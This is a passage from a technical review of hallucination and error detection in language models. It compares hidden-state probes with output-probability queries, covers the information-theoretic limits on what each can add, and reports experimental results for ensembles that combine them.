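On HaluEval, DRIFT scores far higher than P(True), but the text-only control scores even higher. When the researchers had the model answer the HaluEval questions freely, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute most of the original score to how the benchmark was built. Some of the drop may also have occurred because ChatGPT wrote the original wrong answers, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder for its probe to detect.

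On HaluBench, both probes still beat P(True) by 0.31, each averaging 0.879 over twelve models. The methods that did well learned from labels, while most label-free methods scored below 0.7. But the text-only control reached 0.77, so wording may account for part of the probes' success.

The advantage disappears on RAGTruth, a dataset that tests whether answers stay faithful to documents in the prompt. Both probes score slightly below chance, even though they were trained on RAGTruth's own labels. That training makes it less likely that they failed because they were detecting factual truth, since an answer can be true and still unsupported by the documents.

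The paper's text and results table disagree in places, so its figures need some caution. The text puts every method on RAGTruth between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table has one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The text also describes the text-only control as close to chance on freely generated answers, but the table has it at 0.77.

### Mistakes that the model repeats

Detectors with the same AUROC can also catch different kinds of mistakes. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions into types by how the answers varied. They then trained a separate probe to recognise each type from the hidden states of the model's usual answer. The ranges cover four models.

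| Type of question | Definition | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half of the samples | 0.81–0.88 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Two competing | Right and wrong answers about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer in at least half of the samples | 0.59–0.67 |

These scores measure how well a probe trained for the purpose can distinguish each type of error from all the others, not how well a single correctness probe performs on each type. Hidden states clearly indicate when a model will give many different answers to the same question, but they indicate much less clearly when it will keep repeating the same mistake.

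A probe that mainly detects uncertainty would miss confident mistakes because the model is about as certain of them as of its correct answers. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are confident and correct, 40% are uncertain guesses that turn out wrong, and 10% are confident mistakes. The probe scores every confident answer 0.9 and every guess 0.2. It therefore ranks four fifths of the wrong answers below all the correct ones. The other fifth tie with the correct answers, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90, even though the probe can't distinguish confident mistakes from correct answers.

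On a dataset with only confident mistakes, the same probe would score 0.5. Probes may transfer poorly partly because the mix of guesses and confident mistakes differs between tasks. The probe's failure on confident mistakes also matters in practice, because users may already distrust an answer that changes each time they ask.

Real probes seem to detect more than uncertainty. When Mistral-7b-instruct mostly repeated one wrong answer but the right one was also among its samples, Orgad and colleagues' correctness probe picked the right one about half the time. Judging an answer without others to compare it to is harder, and Xi and colleagues' probe assigned fairly high confidence to wrong answers that the model kept choosing.

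TruthfulQA is a useful test here because models often repeat common misconceptions confidently. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods, which measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, scored 0.27 on it, so it tended to rank false answers as more reliable than true ones. Average token probability scored 0.51. The single-layer probe scored 0.75, which suggests that training on labelled misconceptions can teach a probe to recognise some confident falsehoods. However, the text-only control scored 0.69 on the same answers.

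## When combining probabilities and hidden states can help

If a probe and a query catch different mistakes, a predictor that uses both should beat either one. In theory, though, it is puzzling that next-token probabilities would add anything to a probe on the normalised final hidden state z, because the model computes those probabilities from z.

Information theory makes the puzzle precise. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. According to the **data-processing inequality**, applying a function t to X cannot increase it:

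I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let X be z, let Y be whether an answer is correct, and let t be the step that turns z into probabilities. The probabilities then contain no information about correctness that z lacks, and they may contain less. The full list of logits usually loses nothing, because it has tens of thousands of entries while z has only a few thousand coordinates. The loss comes from keeping only a few entries, such as those for "true" and "false".

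In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured this loss in three models that take both images and text. They asked the models whether a picture contained a particular object, then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the picture. Probes of the hidden states recovered nearly everything, including the colours of background objects. Probes of the "Yes" and "No" logits mainly recovered facts that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Probes of larger sets of logits also recovered details that the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's material.

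The inequality also implies that hidden states can't add information to the text of a question and answer, because for a given model that text determines every hidden state. According to *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* concluded from this that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. A function that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number preserves all the mutual information, but no practical classifier could do much with those numbers.

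### What the probabilities can add

The inequality applies to an ideal reader with unlimited computation and perfect knowledge of how hidden states relate to correctness. A real probe falls short of this ideal in several ways.

A probe is usually trained on few labels. On a true-or-false question, the query's score is a linear function of the hidden state z, so it corresponds to a direction in z. A probe would have to find that direction among thousands of dimensions, perhaps from a few hundred examples. Adding the query's score as an input means the probe doesn't have to learn the direction from the labels.

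A linear probe also can't compute every useful function of z. Suppose it has to predict whether the model's own answer, "true" or "false", will be correct. Let s be the model's log-odds of "true", and suppose the model is usually right when s is −3 or 3 but often wrong when s is −0.5 or 0.5. A linear function of s can't be higher at both −3 and 3 than at the values in between. The probability of the model's chosen answer is, at about 0.95 when s is −3 or 3 and 0.62 when s is −0.5 or 0.5.

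Finally, a probe typically reads one layer at one token, while many queries use information from other hidden states. The probability of a long answer combines final states from several positions. P(True) uses another prompt, which produces new hidden states. Repeated sampling runs the model many times and shows which complete answers it tends to give. The inequality for a single state z doesn't cover any of these queries.

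### Measuring information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. They first define the uncertainty that remains after the best predictor in V has seen X:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(y | x) over all f in V

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the true label y. The **usable information** is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best predictor that receives no input:

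I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose half of the answers are correct. Without any input, the best prediction is 50% for every answer, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 bit. Now suppose the best linear probe gives the true label a probability of 80% on four fifths of the answers and 20% on the rest. The remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits, so the hidden states contain 0.28 bits that a linear probe can use.

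If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but is much harder for any realistic reader to classify. Turning s into the probability of the chosen answer is a smaller example of such processing. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a feature creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use.

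To find out what one source adds to another, it isn't enough to compare their separate scores. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. This representation would score worse than the word alone, because ambiguous words are fairly rare, yet it contains exactly what the word lacks. Their method, **conditional probing**, trains one classifier on a baseline B joined to the representation φ and another on B joined to zeros:

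gain = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf can be any measure of performance on test data. If it is the average of log₂ f(y | x), the gain estimates the usable information in φ beyond what B provides.

Conditional probing showed that, in the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that depends on context persists much deeper into the network than separate scores had suggested. Only the information already present in the word embeddings fades in the later layers.

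For truth, B can be the output-side information and φ the hidden state. The result is then how much the hidden state adds to the output-side information. Swapping the two gives how much the query adds to a probe. Knowing how far a probe outperforms a query isn't enough to work out either gain.

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, but researchers must train theirs on limited data. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. The log-odds of a true-or-false query on z add no usable information for a linear probe on z, since the probe could absorb them into its weights. They may still improve a probe trained on 300 labels, so a measured gain can come from a shortage of labels.

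### Whether a gain implies non-linear encoding

Liu and colleagues found that combining their probes and queries sometimes improved accuracy. They concluded that "some information must be encoded non-linearly" in the model's representations. Their argument is that the query would add nothing if a linear probe could extract everything relevant.

This would follow if the probe were the best possible linear one and both methods read the same state. But the query uses the state before the candidate answer and the probe uses the state after it, and some information could be linearly readable only at the first position. On SciQ, whose answers can have several tokens, the query also draws on several states. The trained probe may also differ from the best linear probe because its training set is limited.

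Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could train one linear probe on the joined states from both positions. If it performed as well as the combination of probe and query, non-linear encoding would not be needed to explain the results. They could also train the probe on more labeled examples and see whether the benefit of adding the query shrinks.

Training a non-linear probe is a less conclusive test. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a probe with several layers can compute the target itself, which makes it harder to tell what the hidden states encode from what the probe computes. A non-linear probe may also do worse because it needs more data.

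Results from Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, illustrate the difficulty. They trained different classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to detect its errors on two cybersecurity tasks. One had 1,750 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 8,664 replies in which the model had to recall the identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses. These are the AUROCs from hidden states alone:

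| Classifier | Multiple choice | Recalling identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.829 | 0.944 |
| Neural network | 0.783 | 0.933 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.809 | 0.959 |

Only the decision trees beat the linear probe, and only on the larger dataset. This gives little support to the idea that linear probes miss a lot of non-linear information, but they could still do so for the models and questions that Liu and colleagues used.

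### Combining by a weighted average

The simplest ensemble, which Liu and colleagues used, is a weighted average of the two probabilities:

p(ensemble) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(query)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the probe on the training set.
2. Compute both probabilities for a separate validation set. Liu and colleagues used 500 examples from each dataset.
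3. Try a range of weights, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy.
4. Apply that weight, without further changes, to the test set.

The validation examples have to be separate from the probe's training examples. Choosing λ on the training examples, which the probe may fit almost perfectly, would put nearly all the weight on the probe. The ensemble can't do worse than either method alone on the validation set, because λ = 1 uses only the probe and λ = 0 uses only the query. It can still do worse on the test set, since the chosen weight may suit the validation examples by chance.

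Any bias in the query also carries over into a weighted average. If a query biased towards "true" gives a false claim a probability of 0.90 and the probe gives it 0.20, the equal-weight average is 0.55, so the ensemble wrongly accepts the claim. Recalibrating the query first would avoid this.

### Combining by stacking

**Stacking** trains a second classifier to combine the scores. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, introduced the method for combining any set of predictors. With one probe, one query and 900 labelled answers, it could work like this:

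1. Split the 900 answers into three groups of 300, keeping answers to the same question in the same group.
2. Train a probe on two of the groups and use it to score the third. Repeat this until every answer has a score from a probe that didn't train on it. These are called cross-fitted scores.
3. Compute the query's score for every answer.
4. Train a combiner on the 900 pairs of scores.
5. Train a final probe on all 900 answers. For a new answer, feed its score and the query's score into the combiner.

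A typical combiner is a logistic regression:

p(correct) = sigmoid(a · s(probe) + b · s(query) + c)

where the scores s are log-odds. The weights a and b don't have to add up to one, and the constant c can correct a bias like the one in the last example. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Platt scaling of the probe.

If the combiner trained on the probe's scores for the probe's own training examples, the probe would look almost always right and the query would look unnecessary. Cross-fitting avoids this problem, as the validation set does, but wastes fewer labels. Wolpert's original procedure left out one example at a time, which requires training as many probes as there are examples.

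The combiner should receive scores, not just yes-or-no verdicts. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* found that stacking worked best when the combiner used the confidence of the models being combined as well as their predictions. When two verdicts conflict, the combiner can't tell a confident judgement from a near-guess without scores.

### Why joining all the features can fail

If the query's score is appended to the hidden state and one probe is trained on everything, the probe may make little use of the score, however useful it would be on new questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score would be one number next to 3,584 activations. With 1,000 labelled answers, some combination of the activations will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the pattern is accidental, so the probe can fit them without the score.

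L2 regularisation, a standard safeguard against such accidental patterns, can make this worse. It discourages large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the query's score needs a weight of 2, which adds 4 to that sum. If 1,000 activations each carry the same signal, a weight of 0.002 on each has the same effect but adds only 1,000 × 0.002² = 0.004. The penalty therefore favours a signal spread across many activations, even if somewhat noisier, over a single informative number.

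Rescaling the inputs can help. Li and colleagues standardise each block of numerical features and divide it by √d, where d is the number of features in the block, to bring it to a scale similar to that of their text features. In a joined input, the same step would give six probability features about the same total size as 3,584 activations, so the probabilities would need smaller weights, which are penalised less.

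Stacking avoids the imbalance by reducing the hidden state to one score before it reaches the combiner. Li and colleagues combine one such score with five from different kinds of output-side information. But the combiner then can't use individual activations to identify the kinds of question on which the query is more reliable.

### When averaging reduces the error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for the benefit of averaging, now known as the **ambiguity decomposition**. For two predictions p₁ and p₂ with weights λ and 1 − λ, an average p̄ and a true label y of 0 or 1, it is

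(p̄ − y)² = [λ(p₁ − y)² + (1 − λ)(p₂ − y)²] − λ(1 − λ)(p₁ − p₂)²

The bracket is the average squared error of the two members. The last term, called the ambiguity, measures how much they disagree.

Suppose an answer is correct, so y = 1, and the probe gives it 0.4 while the query gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the ensemble gives 0.65:

- The members' squared errors are 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.185.
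- The ambiguity is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625.
- The ensemble's squared error is 0.35² = 0.1225, which equals 0.185 − 0.0625.

The ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble is always at least as good as the average member, but it can be worse than the best member. On this answer, for example, the query alone has an error of only 0.01.

Combining the probe and the query helps when each is right about answers the other gets wrong. Suppose the probe gives two correct answers 0.4 and 0.9, while the query gives them 0.9 and 0.4. Each method has an average squared error of 0.185 and accepts only one answer. An ensemble that averages their scores gives both answers 0.65, which lowers the error to 0.1225, and accepts both. Liu and colleagues hoped to exploit this heterogeneity.

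Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that the formula applies only to squared error and a weighted arithmetic average. For cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, the corresponding result requires a normalised geometric mean. With two options, this means averaging the log-odds, which turns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.71.

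When the probe and the query disagree, averaging their probabilities with equal weight improves accuracy only if the more confident one is usually right, because the average falls on the same side of 0.5 as the probability further from it. If the probe gives a correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the query gives it 0.1, the average is 0.35, so the ensemble rejects an answer that the probe accepted.

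### Correlated errors and weak members

Averaging the probabilities from a probe and a query helps little if both make the same mistakes. They are likely to share some mistakes when they use the same language model, because the same training text shaped its hidden states and its outputs. If the model has learned a popular misconception, for example, both may give it a high probability.

The decomposition shows how much overlap is too much. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two members' average squared errors, and C the average product of their errors, (p₁ − y)(p₂ − y). The best weight for the first member is

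λ = (E₂ − C) / (E₁ + E₂ − 2C)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Dividing C by √(E₁E₂) gives a correlation ρ, which is 1 if the errors are always proportional. The weaker member deserves some weight only if ρ is below the square root of the smaller error divided by the larger.

The table applies this to a probe with an error of 0.16. It shows the ensemble's error at the best weight, first with an equally good query and then with a weaker one.

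| Correlation of errors | Query error 0.16 | Query error 0.25 | Best weight for the weaker query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0 |

If the probe's and the query's errors are uncorrelated, adding an equally good query halves the probe's error. At a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the error by only a tenth, and adding the weaker query doesn't reduce it at all. Krogh and Vedelsby say more generally that an ensemble member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

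A query that always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.25 and disagrees with the probe on almost every question. It still gets no weight if the probe is well calibrated, because the correlation between their errors is then exactly 0.8. But if the probe is overconfident, averaging it with a constant 50% lowers its squared error by moving its probabilities towards 50%. An ensemble can therefore improve calibration without adding any information, so a fair test would compare it with a recalibrated probe.

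*Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) gives an example of a combination with a weak member, from the related task of marking the false parts of texts about images. Schwartz combined a classifier on the hidden states of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model with the judgements of a 397-billion-parameter model that was only prompted. On validation data, the classifier alone had a rank correlation of 0.457 with human annotations, and the large model alone had 0.253. Giving the classifier 80% of the weight raised the correlation only to 0.462, and equal weights lowered it to 0.330.

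Schwartz explains that the large model did about as well on these data as it would have by marking nothing. On the separate test data, where the large model did better, the ensemble beat the classifier by 0.031. He uses the ambiguity decomposition only as motivation, since it doesn't apply exactly to a rank correlation.

A member of an ensemble can disagree more by being wrong more often, so Wood and colleagues describe diversity as one side of a trade-off, not something to maximise. But when members disagree little, averaging can't help much, and researchers can measure disagreement without labels. If a probe and a query always differ by 0.1, the ambiguity is at most 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so averaging can't bring the squared error more than 0.0025 below the members' average.

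## What ensembles have gained in experiments

Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of the probabilities from a probe and a query, choosing the weight on 500 validation examples. On the test questions, this ensemble was more accurate than the probe alone in four of their six comparisons. With GPT-J, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 62.7% on BoolQ, from 88.6% to 90.5% on SciQ and from 71.0% to 71.3% on CREAK. With GPT2-XL, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 79.7% on SciQ but did not improve it on BoolQ or CREAK.

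On SciQ, GPT2-XL gained 0.9 points from the ensemble, a third of its probe's 2.7-point lead over the query. GPT-J gained 1.9 points, about two fifths of its probe's 4.5-point lead. These figures don't support Liu and colleagues' description of the gains as "nearly as large" as the probe's lead.

These gains were reported without error margins. The gain of 0.2 points on BoolQ is about six questions in 3,000, which could easily be chance. The 1.9 points on SciQ are harder to judge, because the uncertainty depends on how many answers the ensemble changed. If the test set has 1,000 questions, the ensemble got 19 more right than the probe. If it corrected 30 of the probe's answers and spoiled 11, the standard error is about √(30 + 11) ≈ 6 questions, and the gain is three times as large. If it corrected 100 and spoiled 81, the standard error is about 13 questions, and the gain could be luck.

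The pattern across datasets still makes sense. The gains are largest on SciQ, the only dataset where the query works well. On CREAK, GPT-J's query is no better than guessing, so it can add little to the probe's accuracy. On BoolQ, the probe and the query are about equally accurate, so averaging them would help a lot if their errors were independent. The gain is tiny, which suggests that their errors overlap or that neither method is very informative. Both models' queries score exactly 61.8% on BoolQ, as they would if each model gave nearly every question the same answer.

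Fine-tuning the language model on the same kind of labels as the probe helped more than combining the model's answers with the probe's. On SciQ, the fine-tuned GPT2-XL reached about 85.7% accuracy, six points above the ensemble.

### Adding hidden states to a broad set of output signals

Combining one probe with one query can't show whether hidden states are necessary, because a better query might have supplied the same information as the probe. Li and colleagues therefore measured the conditional gain, which is how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses many kinds of information from the model's output.

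Earlier supervised studies compared several signals without isolating this quantity. According to Li and colleagues, *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) used one type of classifier to compare output probabilities, attention, activations and the influence of each input word. Orgad and colleagues compared their transferred probes with logit scores, but only one score at a time.

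Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the two cybersecurity tasks described earlier, multiple-choice questions and recall of identifiers. On the recall task, a reply counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist in the official catalogue. A real identifier that belongs to a different technique passes, so the task tests only for invented identifiers.

The output-side information came in five groups:

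- the answer itself, which is the chosen letter or the identifiers in the reply;
- its surface form, such as length, layout and the overlap of words between options;
- the text of the reply or of the chosen option;
- signals from generation, including token probabilities, their entropy, agreement among repeated answers and, for the recall task, stated confidence;
- the prompt.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on each group and combined the five scores into one detector by stacking. They then built a second detector the same way, adding only a sixth score from a linear probe. The probe used hidden states from a layer 70% of the way through the model, taken at the answer letter or averaged over the identifier's tokens.

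The table gives AUROC for detecting errors. The last two columns show the gain from adding each source to the other. Li and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the gain from adding hidden states. The gain from adding outputs is their score for both sources minus their score for hidden states alone, and has no interval.

| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain from adding hidden states | Gain from adding outputs |
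|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) | 0.0467 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) | 0.0604 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) | 0.0195 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) | 0.0145 |

Adding hidden states improved the detector in all four cases, and every interval for the improvement lies above zero. But a probe that does well alone doesn't necessarily add much. Hidden states detect errors better on recall than on multiple choice, but they add far less on recall because the outputs already detect nearly all the errors. Qwen's outputs alone score 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could score only 0.0111 higher.

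Outputs also add something to hidden states. On multiple choice, the probe alone beats the five groups of output signals for both models, but the combination beats the probe by 0.0195 and 0.0145. These are the relevant gains for someone who already has a probe, but they are reported without intervals.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for Qwen than for Llama, because Li and colleagues fixed their data, features and rules for interpreting the results before they looked at Qwen's labels. They treat the Llama results as exploratory. Their plan already included a second analysis to correct an error in how they had handled some of Qwen's token probabilities. The correction changed the gains only slightly, to 0.0028 on recall and 0.0273 on multiple choice.

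### Why hidden states add so little on the recall task

The outputs' high score on recall depends partly on repeated identifiers. A classifier given only the identifiers in Qwen's replies reached an AUROC of 0.9826. The researchers kept replies to the same prompt together when they split the data into training and test sets, but the same identifier could appear in replies to different prompts. If Qwen invents the same number in several replies, a classifier can learn from the training data that the number is false and recognise it in the test data, without any information about Qwen's confidence.

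Li and colleagues could not repeat the test without any identifier appearing in both the training and the test data, because prompts and identifiers overlap so much that 99.2% of the replies form one connected group. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time, counting only the identifiers in that block.

Qwen's outputs then scored 0.8094, its hidden states 0.8319 and the combination 0.8379. The gain from adding hidden states to outputs rose to 0.0285 (interval 0.0142 to 0.0434), while adding outputs to hidden states gained only 0.0060. This is much closer to the multiple-choice result than to the original recall result. The new test changes what counts as an error, so it isn't a clean estimate of the gain on unfamiliar identifiers, but it suggests that the gain of 0.0016 is a poor guide to how much hidden states would help on new material.

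On the original recall task, the conditional gain stayed small even with a better probe. The researchers turned each identifier into a separate statement that it exists in the catalogue, ran the statement through Qwen and trained the probe on the resulting states. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the conditional gain only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. More than 93% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data, so the improved probe may have memorised identifiers too.

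On multiple choice, the type of classifier mattered more. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network cut the gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, and the interval for the smaller gain includes zero. With decision trees, the gain was 0.0228. The neural network made poor use of the hidden states, so a researcher who tried only that classifier could have wrongly concluded that they add nothing to the outputs. Li and colleagues note that many of the network's training runs hadn't converged.

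### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

Conditional gain is a difference between two scores, so it can rise because the combination improves or because the baseline gets worse. Li and colleagues show this by changing what the output-side detector receives on the multiple-choice task:

| Model | Output-side information | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain from adding hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
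| Qwen | No generation signals | 0.5684 | 0.8292 | 0.8251 | 0.2567 |
| Qwen | All five groups | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama | No generation signals | 0.5595 | 0.7916 | 0.7816 | 0.2221 |
| Llama | All five groups | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama | All five groups and the full reply | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

Without token probabilities and repeated answers, the outputs barely beat guessing, and hidden states appear to add more than 0.2 for both models. Yet this set-up, which shows the largest gain, produces the worst combined detector. It is slightly worse than the probe alone, because the combiner also uses four nearly useless scores.

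For Qwen, almost everything that the outputs contribute on multiple choice comes from the generation signals, which are six numbers such as the entropy over the four letters and how often repeated answers agree. Alone, they score 0.8256, within 0.004 of a probe that uses 3,584 activations, while the other four groups score between 0.49 and 0.58. They also do slightly better than all five groups together, so including the weaker signals lowers the baseline a little. The combination leads these six numbers by 0.0231, compared with 0.0289 over the full baseline.

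The last row of the table corrects a less obvious weakness in the original baseline, which included the text of the option the model chose but not the rest of its reply. This made almost no difference for Qwen, which typically replied with a single letter. But Llama usually explained its choice, with a median length of 886 characters, and the baseline omitted those explanations.

Including the full reply raised the score of Llama's outputs by 0.0224 but the combined score by only 0.0014. The hidden states evidently already contained most of the information about errors that the explanation added. With the explanation included in the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of the original gain had come from information available in the explanation's text.

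A baseline that captured more of the text's meaning might reduce the remainder further. This one used the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, which miss much of that meaning. Li and colleagues suggest adding other text encoders and a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

With the full reply included, the four gains look more alike when measured as a share of the distance between the outputs' AUROC and a perfect score. Hidden states close 14% of that distance for both models on recall, and 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama on multiple choice. Four results from one field are too few to establish a rule, but they don't suggest that hidden states help only when outputs perform badly.

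Probes led queries by large margins in earlier comparisons, but a probe that beats a single prompt or a single logit score by 0.30 might add much less to a classifier that uses several output signals. For instance, when Kirin gave his baseline more information about each logic puzzle, hidden states added 0.053, with an interval that included zero.

### A probe and a trained text detector

Other experiments give indirect evidence about ensembles of probes and queries, because they combine hidden states with something besides the model's own answer probabilities or predict something besides truth.

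*Grounding Probes* reports the largest improvement, in detecting responses that make claims unsupported by the documents in the prompt. A separate language model, called the observer, processed the documents, question and response without generating any text. A linear probe then scored the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response's tokens. The ensemble combined this probe with LettuceDetect, a smaller model that two of the paper's researchers had earlier trained to mark unsupported passages.

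On 2,700 test responses from RAGTruth, the text detector alone had an AUROC of 0.864 and the best probe had 0.894. A weighted average of their scores reached 0.924 (interval 0.913 to 0.935). The gain over the text detector was 0.060 (interval 0.050 to 0.070). The gain over the probe was 0.030, with no published interval.

The detector did slightly better on responses that turned structured data into text, scoring 0.897 to the probe's 0.880, but the probe did much better on summaries, scoring 0.838 to the detector's 0.746. Averaging the two also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), which was 0.101 for the detector, 0.073 for the probe and 0.037 for the ensemble.

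The researchers chose the ensemble's weight on the same data they used to evaluate it, but this made little difference, since equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.9236 instead of 0.9240. They also reported the best of eight pairings of detector and observer, and they estimate that choosing the observer and weight this way inflated the AUROC by about 0.002.

Differences between the models that wrote the responses can't explain the gain either. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so recognising which model wrote a response would help a detector in a pooled test. But when the researchers scored the detectors on each of the six models' responses separately and averaged the results, the probe reached 0.857 and the ensemble 0.896, a slightly larger gain than in the pooled test.

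Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes, by contrast, scored below chance on RAGTruth. One likely reason for the difference is which tokens' hidden states the probes used. In a smaller experiment in *Grounding Probes*, probes scored between 0.63 and 0.70 when they used one token near the end of the response, and between 0.73 and 0.80 when they used an average over the whole response.

The researchers asked the same observers directly whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. They tried only one prompt and didn't add this score to the ensemble, so the experiment doesn't show what the observer's output probabilities would contribute to its probe.

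### Predicting failures of reasoning

Combining a text classifier with a hidden-state probe can work much better than the classifier alone but barely better than the probe alone. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models would end in a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. Their text classifier used eleven features, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Their probe, a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, used hidden states from successive steps of the reasoning.

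The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.778 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.773 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the probe's score raised these by 0.037 and 0.041, with narrow intervals that exclude zero. But the probe alone scored 0.814 and 0.809, so combining it with the classifier's eleven text features improved on it by only about 0.002 and 0.004. Those features didn't include token probabilities, which might still help.

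Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step at which an attempt became impossible to rescue. They compared a probe trained for this purpose with a simple rule that guesses a late step from the length of the reasoning. For the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the correct step in about 46% of cases and the rule in 47%. In roughly a third of cases, only one of the two came that close. Always choosing the better of the two guesses would therefore succeed in more than 60% of cases.

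The researchers averaged five versions of the probe that had different random starting weights, but they didn't combine the probe with the rule. The average beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). Under another training setting, the lead was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. Some of the benefit of an ensemble can therefore come from averaging out random differences between training runs, without any new kind of signal.

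### Combinations with small or uncertain gains

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied whether irrelevant details affect a model's confidence. In one physics problem, they asked for an object's kinetic energy and also mentioned the laboratory's floor area. They changed such details while keeping the correct answer the same, and classed a problem as sensitive if the log-probability of that answer fell by at least 0.5, a drop in probability of about 40% or more.

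For Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier using nine measurements that don't require hidden states, such as entropy and prompt length, reached 0.705. Combining the two gave 0.772. The gain of 0.067 over the nine measurements alone has an interval from −0.001 to 0.137, so 135 problems were too few to show whether adding hidden states helped.

The baseline was also weaker than it should have been. A classifier using only the entropy of the model's next-token distribution scored 0.727, better than the nine measurements together. The full combination beat entropy alone by 0.045. A different probe, which Mishra and colleagues had trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct, scored 0.766 on its own on the same task, only 0.006 below the full combination.

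Combining several internal signals doesn't reliably help either. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) trained separate linear classifiers on the hidden states of each layer and on the outputs of individual attention heads in three models that process images and text. They used stacking to combine up to ten of these classifiers, and compared ensembles based on hidden states, attention outputs or both on two datasets.

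The mixed ensemble had the highest AUROC of the three in two of six cases, by 0.003 and 0.001. In the other four, its AUROC was 0.006 to 0.024 lower than that of the ensemble of hidden states. The standard deviations over five runs were mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, so most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

A wider choice of classifiers can lead to a worse ensemble, even though the selection procedure was free to ignore the attention outputs, because the procedure had little data to work with. One dataset had 1,730 examples. The researchers used a tenth of them for validation and split that tenth in half, using one half to rank the classifiers and the other to pick from a shortlist of forty. With fewer than 90 examples in each half, some classifiers will look good by luck.

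Schwartz's combination of a small classifier and a large prompted model helped on test data but hardly at all on validation data. He suspects that noisy human labels in the validation data hid the large model's usefulness. He had generated training data to make the classifier differ more from the large model, but the share of tokens on which they disagreed rose only from 28.9% to 30.1%. He trained each version of the classifier only once, and the generated data changed scores on single languages by as much as 0.023, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

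### The measured gains side by side

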